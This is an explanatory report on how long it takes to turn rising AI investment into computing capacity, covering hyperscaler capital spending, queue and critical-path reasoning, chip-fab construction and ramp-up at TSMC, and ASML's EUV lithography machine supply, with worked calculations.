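# How long it takes to expand AI computing capacity, chip production and research staff after investment rises

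## How investment turns into computing capacity, and what a lead time measures

AI computing capacity is the stock of specialised processors that sit in data centres, draw power and run AI models. Hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres, pay for much of it. The term usually refers to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. The simplest measure of their investment is capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, machines and chips.

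That spending has grown by about 70% a year since OpenAI released its GPT-4 model in March 2023, according to *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The five companies it covers, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together spent nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025. All but Oracle plan to spend a combined $720–740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX*, in which the independent analyst Fitzgerald (2026) adds up their October guidance. Amazon accounts for about $220 billion of this, Alphabet for up to $205 billion, Microsoft for about $170 billion and Meta for up to $145 billion. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also counts as much as $88 billion from SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI, for a total of $828 billion.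 From January to September 2026, capex at Epoch's five companies doubled to $556.9 billion and exceeded the cash from their operations for the first time since 2011, according to a Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026).

These totals differ partly because they cover different companies, and partly because some firms count finance leases (long rentals that accountants treat as purchases) as capex and others don't. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* lists $416 billion for 2025, well below Epoch's figure, and $777 billion for 2026.

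Capex and capacity also move at different times. In July 2026, Microsoft told investors to expect more than $50 billion of capex in the September quarter, according to Martin (2026), in *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending*. It spent $45.2 billion. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that demand still exceeded supply and attributed the shortfall in spending to late deliveries of capacity from outside providers, according to Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*. Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* reports that the same delays led Microsoft to cut its forecast for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion. A dip in capex can therefore result from late supply even when the money is available. Alphabet, by contrast, had signed future purchase commitments of $924 billion by the end of September, more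 than four times the capex it plans for the whole of 2026, Fitzgerald notes.

### From a funding decision to a running model

When a company funds a large new cluster, production of its chips starts in a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. The processor dies need leading-edge logic, the newest manufacturing processes, which in 2026 are called 3 nm and 2 nm. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Fabs at Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. A packaging line then joins the dies and memory stacks into one unit, usually with TSMC's CoWoS process. Server makers mount these units in racks with ordinary processors,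 networking gear and storage.

Meanwhile, somebody has to construct a building with cooling and power distribution and secure electricity for it. That usually means getting a grid connection, which involves the studies, approvals and equipment a site needs before it may draw power from the public network. As a rough guide to how the money divides, Alphabet's accounts show that about 65% of its technical investment in the September quarter went on servers and networking equipment and 35% on data centres. Every stage also needs people, including electricians, fab technicians and the researchers who run models on the machines.

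An AI company can end up waiting for suppliers far back in the supply chain, even though it places no orders with them. Gallino, a professor of operations at the Wharton School, points to the handful of firms in South Korea and Germany that make the silicon steel inside power transformers, and to the European forging shops that produce shafts for gas turbines.

### What counts as the lead time

Lead time is the time from a credible commitment to spend until the capacity it pays for is in use. It has three parts: the wait for a slot in the supplier's schedule, the construction or manufacturing itself, and the ramp, in which a new factory or production line goes from first output to full output. In a chip factory, much of the ramp consists of raising the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work.

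The split between queueing, construction and ramp-up varies a lot. Gallino reports that turbine makers have filled their order books well into the late 2020s, so a new buyer faces a long queue before manufacturing starts. A new fab takes two to four years to construct, and sometimes longer, according to CNAS, and production then has to ramp up. The last stage is shorter in a data centre, where racks stand idle after delivery until technicians have connected and tested them. On its April earnings call, Microsoft (2026) said that it had cut this "dock-to-live" time for new AI chips by nearly 20% since January in its biggest regions. It also said that its Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin had come online six weeks early, but that is relative to Microsoft's own schedule and doesn't show how long the project took.

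Neither end of a lead time is sharp. In an essay on lead times and compute growth, Epoch AI starts the clock for a fab when investors can credibly signal that they will pay for it, and admits that this is fairly vague. It stops the clock somewhere between the first chips, when yields may be terrible, and production at full capacity. Other people might start from a press release, a signed contract or the first concrete. The choice matters: Epoch puts construction of a US fab at roughly two and a half to three years, but the whole lead time, with permits and preparation, at four to five. TSMC's planned fourth fab in Arizona shows how odd this can get, since customers have already booked all its output and nobody has broken ground. Two honest figures for "a fab" can therefore sit two years apart. (Epoch's general definition is wider still. It runs from the planning of a new AI model to that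 model's deployment.)

### Queues and critical paths

The wait for a slot depends on the supplier's backlog, meaning the orders it has accepted but not yet delivered, and on its throughput, how much it turns out per month or year:

*waiting time = backlog ÷ throughput*

A transformer maker that has 300 units on order and ships 100 a year has a three-year queue, assuming its shipping rate stays constant. If that rate instead grows steadily from 100 a year, doubling every twelve months, the maker clears the 300 units in about 1.6 years.

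It also assumes that suppliers serve customers in order, and that the orders reflect real demand. TSMC reserves capacity for customers with a long record of reliable demand, such as Apple, according to CNAS, so a newcomer may wait longer than average. After the pandemic's chip shortage, manufacturers found that some of their backlog did not reflect real demand, because customers had double-booked to secure supply.

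A large backlog does not necessarily mean that deliveries are late. In April Microsoft reported $627 billion of contracted revenue still to come, only about a quarter of it due within twelve months. Such contracts are designed to run for years. Herrera reports, for example, that the AI developer Anthropic has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing between November 2026 and May 2033. Dividing the backlog by annual revenue therefore gives a rough idea of contract length but doesn't measure delivery delays.

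For a whole project, the quantity that matters is the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another:

*total lead time = length of the critical path*

In an invented but plausible example, the building takes 18 months, the chips 8 months, and the transformers and grid connection 30 months. Installation and testing take another 3 months once everything is on site. These steps add up to 59 months, but the project takes 33 because the first three can start on the same day. Paying the builder to finish half a year sooner would save no time, because the project would still have to wait for power. Cutting a year from the wait for power would shorten the project by a full year. The building and the power would then each take 18 months, so any further gain would require speeding up both.

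Money can also shorten a project by letting developers do steps in parallel instead of in sequence. Epoch AI mentions developers who might apply for permits before they have funding, and large sites built in phases, several buildings at a time. But a developer may want to prove the design with the first building before starting the rest, which would make that work sequential again.

### Ordering ahead of demand

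A long lead time doesn't slow growth if buyers order early enough for deliveries to keep pace with demand. But the longer the lead time, the further ahead buyers have to forecast demand. If demand multiplies by *g* every year and the lead time is *L* years, an order placed today has to match *gᴸ* times today's demand.

CNAS puts the growth of AI compute production at more than threefold a year, so a tripling of demand is a reasonable case to work through. Equipment with an 8-month lead time then calls for an order of 3^(8/12), or about 2.1 times today's demand. For a data centre that takes 18 months the multiple is 3^1.5, about 5.2. For a fab that takes three years it is 27. The same sum at other growth rates gives:

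| Lead time | Demand doubles yearly | Demand triples yearly | Demand quadruples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (equipment) | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 18 months (data centre) | 2.8 | 5.2 | 8 |
| 3 years (fab) | 8 | 27 | 64 |

Suppose that everyone plans for tripling and demand quadruples. The equipment buyer ends up with about 83% of what is needed, the data-centre developer with 65%, and the fab owner with 42%. If demand only doubles, the fab owner has built more than three times what is needed. The shortage comes entirely from a forecasting error, since nobody in this example was slow or short of money. The same error has a much larger effect where lead times are longest.

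A 27-fold increase in computing power does not require 27 times as many wafers, because newer chips deliver more computing power per dollar and per wafer. If demand on fabs grew only as fast as hyperscaler capex, at 70% a year, it would be 4.9 times as high after three years. Building for that much growth would still be risky for fab owners, and suppliers that have been through past gluts tend to build less than their customers ask for.

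Companies can misjudge their own spending even in a year already under way. In January 2026 the four hyperscalers' guidance for that year totalled just over $640 billion, in Fitzgerald's tally (which includes his own estimate for Microsoft). By July it was $720–745 billion, at least a tenth higher. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the four months to April, according to CNAS, which also cites reports that Google could not raise its chip production to meet its 2026 targets because it had not secured enough manufacturing capacity. The next forecasts could as easily be too high. In a Bank of America survey, 52% of fund managers expect at least one hyperscaler to announce a spending cut within six months, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). Gallino argues that when lead times are long and demand is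 uncertain, the decision that matters most is how much capacity to build, which is made years before anyone places an order.

### Why the scarcest input sets output

Computing capacity requires chips, buildings and electricity together, so the scarcest of them sets the total. A company with 100,000 chips, floor space for 80,000 and power for 60,000 can run only 60,000. Buying more chips would not raise that number. Doubling the power supply would raise it by a third, to 80,000, at which point floor space would become the limit.

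Power was the industry's most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, but chips became the tightest one in 2026, according to CNAS. The scarce part within the chip supply chain has also changed, with packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rather than logic dies limiting production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said the bottleneck "goes back and forth". It also differs between firms. In late 2025, Microsoft still named energy as its main worry.

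One shortage can cause another. CNAS points out that a company that expects to run out of power will not order chips it cannot switch on. Chipmakers then see weaker demand and hold back on new capacity, so when the power does arrive, there are too few chips to use it.

The rule is a little too strict, because buyers can substitute to some extent. Meta has said that it will run some older data centres for longer than planned because it can't get new servers fast enough. For several years AI companies also got more wafers and memory without any new fabs, by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops. The supply they can gain this way is running out, because AI now takes most of the world's DRAM, the standard working memory of computers.

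Once spare capacity has run out, extra money mostly pushes up prices. How much depends on the supply elasticity, the percentage by which quantity supplied rises when the price rises by 1%. Suppose, for illustration, that a component has a low short-run elasticity of 0.2. Buyers who spend 70% more will then pay about 56% more per unit and get about 9% more units. If the elasticity is 2, as it might be after suppliers have had years to build capacity, the same extra spending buys about 42% more units at prices about 19% higher.

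Prices in 2025 and 2026 look much more like the low-elasticity case. Some DRAM prices rose by more than 600% in 2025, CNAS reports, and renting an H100, an Nvidia chip released in 2022, costs more than it did several years ago, although computing hardware normally gets cheaper with age. When long contracts already cover a supplier's output, a later buyer can't get capacity at any price. Higher prices therefore account for some of the growth in capital spending. Meta attributed one increase in its 2026 forecast to "higher component pricing", according to IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026). Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, expects more expensive memory and storage to account for part of the coming rise in the company's spending, according to *微軟資本支出低於預期* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

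Computing capacity is still growing quickly. Microsoft added a gigawatt of data-centre capacity in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) informally estimates that the world's capacity to serve tokens, the chunks of text that language models read and write, is growing three- to fourfold a year. Demand for tokens appears to be growing about tenfold a year.

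## Building a leading-edge chip fab and bringing it to full output

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the company needs two to three years to build a new fab and another one to two to ramp up production. A new fab therefore takes three to five years to reach full output. At that pace, a fab started when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 would reach full output between late 2025 and late 2027.

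Three months later, on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei gave a longer lead time of five to seven years for A14, the process that will follow 2 nm. That figure includes developing the process itself, which TSMC doesn't have to do again when it builds another fab for 3 nm chips, so it is not a measure of how long it takes to build a factory.

### From an empty site to a finished wafer

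A fab needs a lot of land, water and power. VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites estimates of about five million gallons of water a day and, for a leading-edge fab, as much electricity in a year as 50,000 homes. The site should also be free of earthquakes and well away from motorways and railways, because vibration disturbs the machines. (Taiwan has plenty of earthquakes, so builders can evidently engineer around some of this.)

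In 2017, White House science advisers estimated that getting permits for a large US fab took 12 to 18 months, according to *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*, a 2022 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. They mainly blamed the Clean Air Act, which requires a permit before construction begins. Federal subsidies could have lengthened the wait because they triggered federal environmental review, and a full environmental impact statement took 4.5 years on average between 2013 and 2018. Congress exempted many subsidised fabs from that review in 2024. Chipmakers can also shorten the wait for later fabs by buying enough land at the start to build them beside the first.

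The building, or shell, accounts for 20–40% of the capital cost of a new site, by VerWey's figures. Inside it, builders build a clean room, where filtered air keeps dust off the wafers, and install pipes for pure water, gases and chemicals. Getting from the start of construction to the arrival of the first machines took about 20 months at TSMC's first Arizona fab, from April 2021 to December 2022. It took a little over two years at TSMC's Kaohsiung site in southern Taiwan, from the second half of 2022 to November 2024.

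Because the shell is slow to build but costs less than the machines, a chipmaker unsure about demand could build the shell early and buy the machines later. In April an analyst asked Wei whether TSMC planned to build more clean-room space, since a lack of it seemed to be slowing new capacity. Wei answered only that TSMC was speeding up both clean-room construction and machine purchases.

Installing the machines is also a large job. An EUV lithography machine, which prints the finest chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, ships in 40 freight containers, and technicians then have to reassemble, connect and calibrate it. TSMC had finished construction of its second Arizona fab by April 2026, was still installing machines in October, and expects volume production in the third quarter of 2027. That schedule leaves at least 14 months between the finished building and volume production. Some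 of that time may be spent waiting for machines, which Wei described as scarce in June (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

Before it sells chips in volume, the fab also has to qualify its process. Engineers run test wafers until every step stays within tight limits and the finished chips pass reliability tests. With a new process, some customers take wafers before this work is complete and accept the risk that the chips won't perform as planned. TSMC intends to start this "risk production" for its A14 process in 2027 and volume production about a year later, in 2028. A second fab for the same process should get through qualification faster, since its engineers only need to match a recipe that already works.

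A qualified process can still waste most of its wafers. In the simplest model of yield, defects land at random and a chip works only if none of them hits it:

*yield = e^(−A × D)*

Here *A* is the area of the chip and *D* is the number of defects per unit of area. Suppose a new process leaves 0.5 defects per square centimetre. About 61% of phone chips measuring 1 cm² would work, but fewer than 2% of AI processor dies measuring 8 cm². If engineers cut the defects to 0.1 per square centimetre, the yields rise to 90% and 45%. The same machines would then make about 25 times as many working AI dies from the same number of wafers. The real difference is smaller because designers build in spare circuits and sell dies with a few faulty parts switched off. Even so, an immature process reduces the yield of large dies the most. In July 2026 TSMC reported a yield close to 90% for an A14 test circuit,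 a 256-megabit block of memory. This is encouraging for A14, but the test circuit is far smaller than an AI die.

A leading-edge wafer goes through more than a thousand steps in the fab, and a common estimate is that this takes three to four months. As a crude check, TSMC held 87 days of inventory at the end of June 2026, much of it presumably unfinished wafers, and attributed an increase of seven days since March mainly to the 2 nm ramp. A fab that starts more wafers today will therefore ship more chips next quarter at the earliest. The delay also slows work on yield. Inspections along the line catch many problems early, but engineers who change one of the first steps may wait months to test a finished chip. At three and a half months per wafer, they get three or four complete attempts a year.

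A fab reaches full capacity a year or more after its official "volume production" date, as TSMC's 2 nm process illustrates. TSMC started volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025, but in the first quarter of 2026, 2 nm was still too small to appear in its revenue breakdown. The process reached 3% of wafer revenue in the second quarter and 8% in the third, according to the news site Observer, which means its revenue roughly tripled in three months. Even then, most of a year after the official start, 2 nm brought in only about a quarter as much as 3 nm. The ramp is nevertheless going well. TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026) reports that, by TSMC's account, yields have improved faster than they did for 3 nm.

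### Construction times at 635 fabs

Wei's figure of two to three years is a round number, and he repeated it when an analyst asked him about a possible competitor. VerWey's study provides an independent but old check. He selected about 635 fabs from World Fab Forecast, an industry database. All were on new sites, started construction in 1990 or later, and were producing by 1 December 2020. He counted the days from the start of construction to the start of production for each fab, then averaged them by region and decade.

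The overall average was 682 days, a little under two years. Japan was fastest at 584 days, followed by South Korea (620), Taiwan (654), Europe and the Middle East (690), China (701), the Americas (736) and South-East Asia (781).

The US average went from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, a rise of 38%, while the number of new US fabs fell from 55 to 22. Other countries didn't slow down like this. Taiwan's average rose from 610 days in the 1990s to 703 in the 2000s, then fell to 642 in the 2010s. China built 95 new fabs in the 2010s, up from 14 in the 1990s, and its average fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675.

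VerWey attributes part of the American slowdown to permits. He may be right, but his data are only weak evidence for this because he measures from the start of construction, which leaves out any earlier wait for permits. Later permits, such as those for hazardous chemicals, could still have slowed projects. So could a loss of experienced builders as the US built fewer and fewer fabs. And with only 22 projects in the last decade, a few very slow ones could raise the average a lot.

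The bigger problem for a forecaster is that the study leaves out permits and preparation and ends when production begins, not when the fab reaches full output. Adding 12 to 18 months for permits and Wei's one to two years of ramp-up to the 918-day average gives four and a half to six years for a new US site to reach full output. That is somewhat longer than Epoch AI's figure of four to five years, although Epoch defines its endpoint less precisely.

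The study also excludes extensions of existing fabs, which TSMC and Samsung often build. Extensions may well be faster because the land, power and staff are already there, so the study may overstate how long it takes to add capacity. But it includes only fabs that were producing by the end of 2020, which leaves out the slowest projects from the late 2010s, so its averages for that decade are probably too low.

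The averages also mix small fabs for older chips with very large ones. VerWey gives separate figures for fabs that can start at least 100,000 wafers a month. Taiwan's four took 731 days on average, 77 more than Taiwanese fabs in general, but China's 32 took 655, less than the Chinese average, so it's hard to conclude much about the effect of size. The study doesn't cover the period after 2020, when the most advanced fabs became much more expensive and the US began to subsidise them.

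### Arizona and Kaohsiung

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and said production would start in 2024. In July 2023, with machines already in the building, it postponed production to 2025 and blamed a shortage of skilled workers to install them. The fab nevertheless met the original target, entering high-volume production in the fourth quarter of 2024, according to a copy of a TSMC earnings call on SemiWiki, a semiconductor forum. That was about four and a half years after the announcement and three and a half years after construction began. The time from the start of construction was about a year longer than VerWey's US average for the 2010s.

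TSMC built its Kaohsiung fab at nearly the same time as its Arizona fab, and only a few months faster. Construction began in 2022, and the site was one of two where TSMC started making 2 nm chips in volume in late 2025, a little over three years later.

But the two projects lost time at different stages. After the first machines arrived, Kaohsiung took about one year to reach volume production and Arizona took about two. Arizona should have been easier, since TSMC was copying a 4 nm process it already ran in Taiwan, whereas the 2 nm process at Kaohsiung was new. Kaohsiung's total may also overstate how long construction has to take there. TSMC originally planned the site for older chips and later switched to 2 nm, and a 2 nm fab could not have opened before the process was ready.

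TSMC's second Arizona fab is due to start production around a year later than first planned. In December 2022 TSMC planned to start production there in 2026, but by April 2024 the date was 2028. TSMC then brought it forward to the second half of 2027 and, in October 2026, to the third quarter of 2027. 聯合新聞網 reports this as better than expected, though it is at most a few months earlier than the previous plan. TSMC has started construction on a third Arizona fab, and early in 2026 it was applying for permits for the fourth.

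### More wafers from existing fabs

TSMC's revenue from 3 nm chips grew by about 70% between the first and third quarters of 2026, before any of its new 3 nm fabs had opened. This estimate assumes that wafer revenue grew in line with the company's total revenue, and it uses the rise in 3 nm's share of wafer revenue from 25% to 33%. Higher prices probably explain some of the growth, and TSMC hasn't broken down the rest, but a determined chipmaker can clearly get a good deal more output from its existing fabs.

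One method is to convert older lines. In Tainan, TSMC is adapting machines that made 5 nm chips to make 3 nm chips, which is possible because the two processes share much of their equipment. It also shifts work between its 7 nm, 5 nm and 3 nm lines when one has spare capacity. Converting a line skips construction, but every converted machine reduces 5 nm capacity. Some of the lost output would have been AI chips, since Nvidia's previous generations use a 4 nm version of the 5 nm process. The loss looks small so far. By the same rough calculation, 5 nm revenue was about $13 billion in both the first and third quarters, though price rises could have offset a drop in the number of wafers sold.

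TSMC has also been running its machines harder. Its 3 nm lines were working at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and have been near or above 100% since late that year, according to CNAS. Going from 70% to 100% produces 43% more wafers without new machines, but it can only happen once. To get above 100%, TSMC has postponed maintenance. This probably adds only a modest amount of output, and TSMC will lose some of it later when the machines stop for servicing or break down.

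The third method, outbidding phone makers for wafers, adds nothing to total output, and AI companies don't have much left to gain from it. In the third quarter, smartphones accounted for 21% of TSMC's revenue, and high-performance computing, its category for AI processors and other computer chips, accounted for 68%, according to a transcript of its October call published by the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. If TSMC gave every phone wafer to high-performance computing customers, and each wafer earned the same as before, revenue from high-performance computing would rise by about 31%. That revenue has been growing by 20% or more a quarter, so the extra wafers would cover about four months of growth. TSMC has not made such a complete shift. Phone chips' share of revenue has fallen, but TSMC earned slightly more from them in the third quarter than in the first.

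Chip designers can also shift manufacturing capacity among their own products. In March 2026, when it was unclear whether Nvidia could sell its H200 chips in China, the company moved TSMC capacity from the H200 to its newer Vera Rubin chips, CNAS reports. This gave American customers more chips without increasing the world's wafer output.

### What is under construction in late 2026

On 15 October 2026 Wei said that TSMC was expanding at an unprecedented pace, with nearly 20 facilities under way: 13 in Taiwan and five or six overseas. The count includes packaging plants as well as wafer fabs. (Wallstreetcn's summary puts it at nearly 25, but its own transcript of the call has nearly 20, as does Observer.) The wafer fabs with published dates are these:

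| Fab | Process | Position in October 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first fab | 4 nm | In production | Achieved in Q4 2024 |
| Hsinchu and Kaohsiung | 2 nm | Ramping up | Achieved in Q4 2025 |
| Tainan, announced by April 2026 | 3 nm | On schedule | Target: first half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | 3 nm | Installing machines | Target: Q3 2027 |
| Tainan, announced in October 2026 | 3 nm | Newly announced | Target: first half of 2028 |
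| Japan, second fab | 3 nm | On schedule | Target: 2028 |

TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches its original target, but it is making an exception for 3 nm. The new fabs are arriving quickly partly because some were already under way when TSMC set out its 3 nm plan in April. The Arizona building was complete, and the Japanese fab was an existing project that TSMC switched to 3 nm.

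The latest Tainan fab has the most ambitious schedule. TSMC expects volume production roughly 15 to 20 months after announcing it, less than the 21 months that new Taiwanese fabs averaged in the 2010s from the start of construction. The fab will be in an existing cluster, so TSMC can draw on nearby staff and infrastructure and may have begun preparations before the announcement. If TSMC meets the target, that will be good evidence that extending an existing site is much faster than building on a new one.

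TSMC planned to begin ramping up five 2 nm fabs in 2026, according to TechNode, and 聯合新聞網 reports that the company expects annual capacity for the 2 nm family to more than double in 2027. Much of that increase should come from fabs TSMC has already built, because many of the lines ran for only part of 2026 or well below their eventual output. Little of the added capacity will be available to new buyers, since CNAS reports that customers have booked the 2 nm capacity through 2028.

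TSMC's largest announcement has no dates. In July it added $100 billion to its planned investment in Arizona, for a total of $265 billion, and Wei said this would probably pay for four or more additional fabs, including packaging plants. When two analysts asked for a timetable, he said that TSMC had a plan but no firm schedule, and that the pace would depend on the market and customers' demand. Forecasters shouldn't start counting construction time yet for these fabs, or for any in Texas, where TSMC has sent teams to look at possible sites.

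Elon Musk is developing a chip factory project called Terafab with Tesla and SpaceX. On a SpaceX call on 20 October, he said he was aiming for a first test chip in May or June 2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028, but acknowledged considerable uncertainty, Observer reports. At the US average of 918 days, a fab would have to start construction between late December 2025 and late June 2026, with permits already granted, to begin production in that half-year. At Japan's average of 584 days, it could start as late as November 2026 and still begin production by mid-2028. The schedule is therefore possible for the building if construction goes much faster than is usual for American fabs.

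The manufacturing process is a harder problem. Wei says it takes more than five years to develop a technology and a product, prepare the capacity and ramp it up. He has an interest in discouraging a rival, but TSMC's own A14 plan fits the claim, even though TSMC has decades of experience that a newcomer lacks. A licence or a partnership could save Terafab much of that time. Wei has said TSMC is discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity, on the condition that TSMC operates the factory. Musk has since repeated that Terafab will run its facilities independently, and neither company has announced an agreement.

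Tesla has cut its forecast for 2026 capital spending from more than $25 billion to about $20 billion, although Observer notes that this doesn't show that Terafab's timetable has changed. If the test chip arrives in mid-2027, it will show that Terafab can make a working circuit. Whether the factory can supply AI chips in quantity will depend on its yields in the year or two after that.

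## Lithography and other chipmaking machines

Only the Dutch company ASML makes the EUV lithography machines that every 3 nm or 2 nm fab needs. ASML expects to ship about 65 of its standard model in 2026, at roughly $200 million each. In October it acknowledged that it won't be able to meet demand in 2027 or 2028, according to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026).

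### What the machine does, and why nobody else makes it

A lithography machine shines light onto a mask, which carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, and projects a shrunken image of it onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive material. Other machines then etch the pattern and deposit new material before the wafer returns for its next layer. Older lithography machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, with a wavelength of 193 nm or more. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, so one exposure can print a fine pattern that would take several exposures with DUV. Chipmakers still use DUV for coarser layers. The best DUV machines, called immersion systems, put a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image.

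EUV light is hard to produce and to steer. In an EUV machine, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second and turns them into plasma, which gives off the light. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Even the best mirrors lose about 30% of the light at each reflection, so less than 3% is left after ten reflections.

Two German companies are the only suppliers of the parts of an EUV machine that are hardest to make. Zeiss makes the mirrors and Trumpf makes the lasers. ASML worked with them for about two decades before chipmakers could use EUV in production, and its old rivals Nikon and Canon gave up on the technology. A new competitor would need another source of mirrors and lasers as well as its own machine design.

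ASML also sells a newer "high-NA" version, which prints finer detail because its mirrors collect light from a wider angle. It costs about $400 million, according to *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years* (Jacob, 2026). ASML expects to sell only four or five in 2026, so the figures below are for the standard "low-NA" machines.

### The lead time behind the fab's lead time

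In July, ASML (2026) said it planned to expand its capacity by 30% in 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* (2026) converts these percentages into numbers of machines. The 2025 figure for EUV comes from Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

| Year | Low-NA EUV | DUV immersion | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
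| 2025 | 44 | about 130 | Shipped |
| 2026 | about 65 | about 130 | Expected |
| 2027 | about 85 | about 170 | Planned |
| 2028 | about 110 | about 220 | Under study |

ASML has gradually raised its plans. In April it spoke of at least 60 EUV machines in 2026 and at least 80 in 2027, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). It is now considering perhaps a dozen more than 110 for 2028.

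ASML can grow this quickly because it doesn't need new buildings for any of the increases it announced in July. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said on a call transcribed in StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026) that the company is moving prototypes and research machines out of its assembly bays and assembling each machine faster. He added that ASML is also drawing on investments that it and its suppliers made years ago in the parts with the longest lead times.

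These methods will eventually run out. ASML has started building a second campus in Eindhoven, but the first phase won't be complete until 2029. Suppose it is finished in the middle of that year, ASML takes six months to assemble the first machines there, and a chipmaker takes another six to twelve months to install them and ramp up. Those machines would then produce their first chips in the second half of 2030, about four years after construction began. Chipmakers can't shorten this wait much by offering more money today.

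Zeiss has to expand too. Li (2026), in *Zeiss races to break ASML's EUV optics bottleneck*, reported in July that Zeiss was adding capacity in Germany to relieve a critical constraint on ASML's output. In October, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that Zeiss and the other suppliers were not the limiting factor. The expansion may already have eased the constraint, though ASML has reason to reassure investors.

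Zeiss has already delayed ASML's deliveries once, because ASML told it in 2025 to prepare for far fewer immersion systems than chipmakers turned out to want. Immersion shipments were therefore low in the first half of 2026, and ASML has had to catch up in the second half.

### From order to working machine

An EUV machine arrives more than a year after a chipmaker orders it, according to Jacob. Epoch AI puts the wait at 12 to 18 months, and The Korea Times' *Securing equipment emerges as new variable for Korea's chip expansion plans* (2026) gives 18 months to two years as typical for chipmaking equipment. The longer estimate is probably more accurate now, because by July ASML already had nearly all the EUV orders it could fill in 2027. Most buyers who order in late 2026 will therefore have to wait until 2028.

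Customers can't order much further in advance either. Some want to order for 2029 and 2030, but ASML is holding off. Dassen said he did not want to accept orders from three customers and then tell a fourth that ASML had sold out. ASML also requires down payments that are "enough to hurt" if a customer cancels, which should discourage speculative orders.

Epoch estimates that upgrading an existing fab takes about two years in total, including six to twelve months for installation and ramp-up after delivery. At TSMC's new sites in Kaohsiung and Arizona, installation and ramp-up took one to two years.

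For a new fab, much of the wait for machines can overlap with construction. Suppose the building is ready for machines after 20 months, as in Arizona. If the chipmaker orders them the day construction starts, a delivery time of 18 months causes no delay, while 24 months causes a delay of four months. A chipmaker that already has clean-room space has to wait the full delivery time.

Upgrading existing machines is much quicker. ASML (2026) said in an interview published with its July results that many upgrades are mainly software and take up little machine time, so the fab gets more output almost at once. The company expects its revenue from servicing and upgrades to grow by more than 30% in 2026.

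### TSMC's revised needs and the other machines

At the SEMICON Taiwan trade show in September 2026, Cliff Hou, TSMC's deputy co-chief operating officer, said the company had repeatedly raised its estimate of the equipment it would need that year. The estimate was 1.5 times its end-of-2025 level in the first quarter and 1.9 times by July, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply* (2026). A supplier that had prepared only for the original estimate could have met just 53% of the July one. These figures cover all of TSMC's equipment, so its need for EUV machines may have grown by a different amount.

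Fabs and packaging plants also need machines that etch, deposit, clean, inspect and test. These normally arrive much sooner than EUV machines, but Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* says that delivery, which used to take three to six months, now takes as long as eight, citing supply-chain sources relayed by the research firm TrendForce. It also says that TSMC placed this year's orders at existing prices instead of pressing for its usual discounts, apparently because it cared more about getting the machines on time.

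An eight-month wait is unlikely to delay a new fab, since the building takes more than twice as long to construct. The wait matters more to a company adding a packaging line or converting old equipment in a building it already has, because the two to five extra months can add directly to the total lead time.

### How many AI chips a year of EUV machines could support

A chipmaker can estimate how many EUV machines it needs from three numbers:

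*machines needed = monthly wafers × EUV layers per wafer ÷ wafers exposed per machine per month*

ASML's current model can process 230 wafers an hour, according to Tom's Hardware. Real output is lower, because machines stop for maintenance and the finest layers need more light, which slows each exposure. Suppose a machine averages 100 wafers an hour over the whole month, or 72,000 exposures in 30 days. TSMC doesn't publish the number of EUV layers in its 3 nm process, so take 20 as a working assumption. A fab that makes 50,000 wafers a month would then need

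*50,000 × 20 ÷ 72,000 = 13.9*

or 14 machines, which would cost about $2.8 billion.

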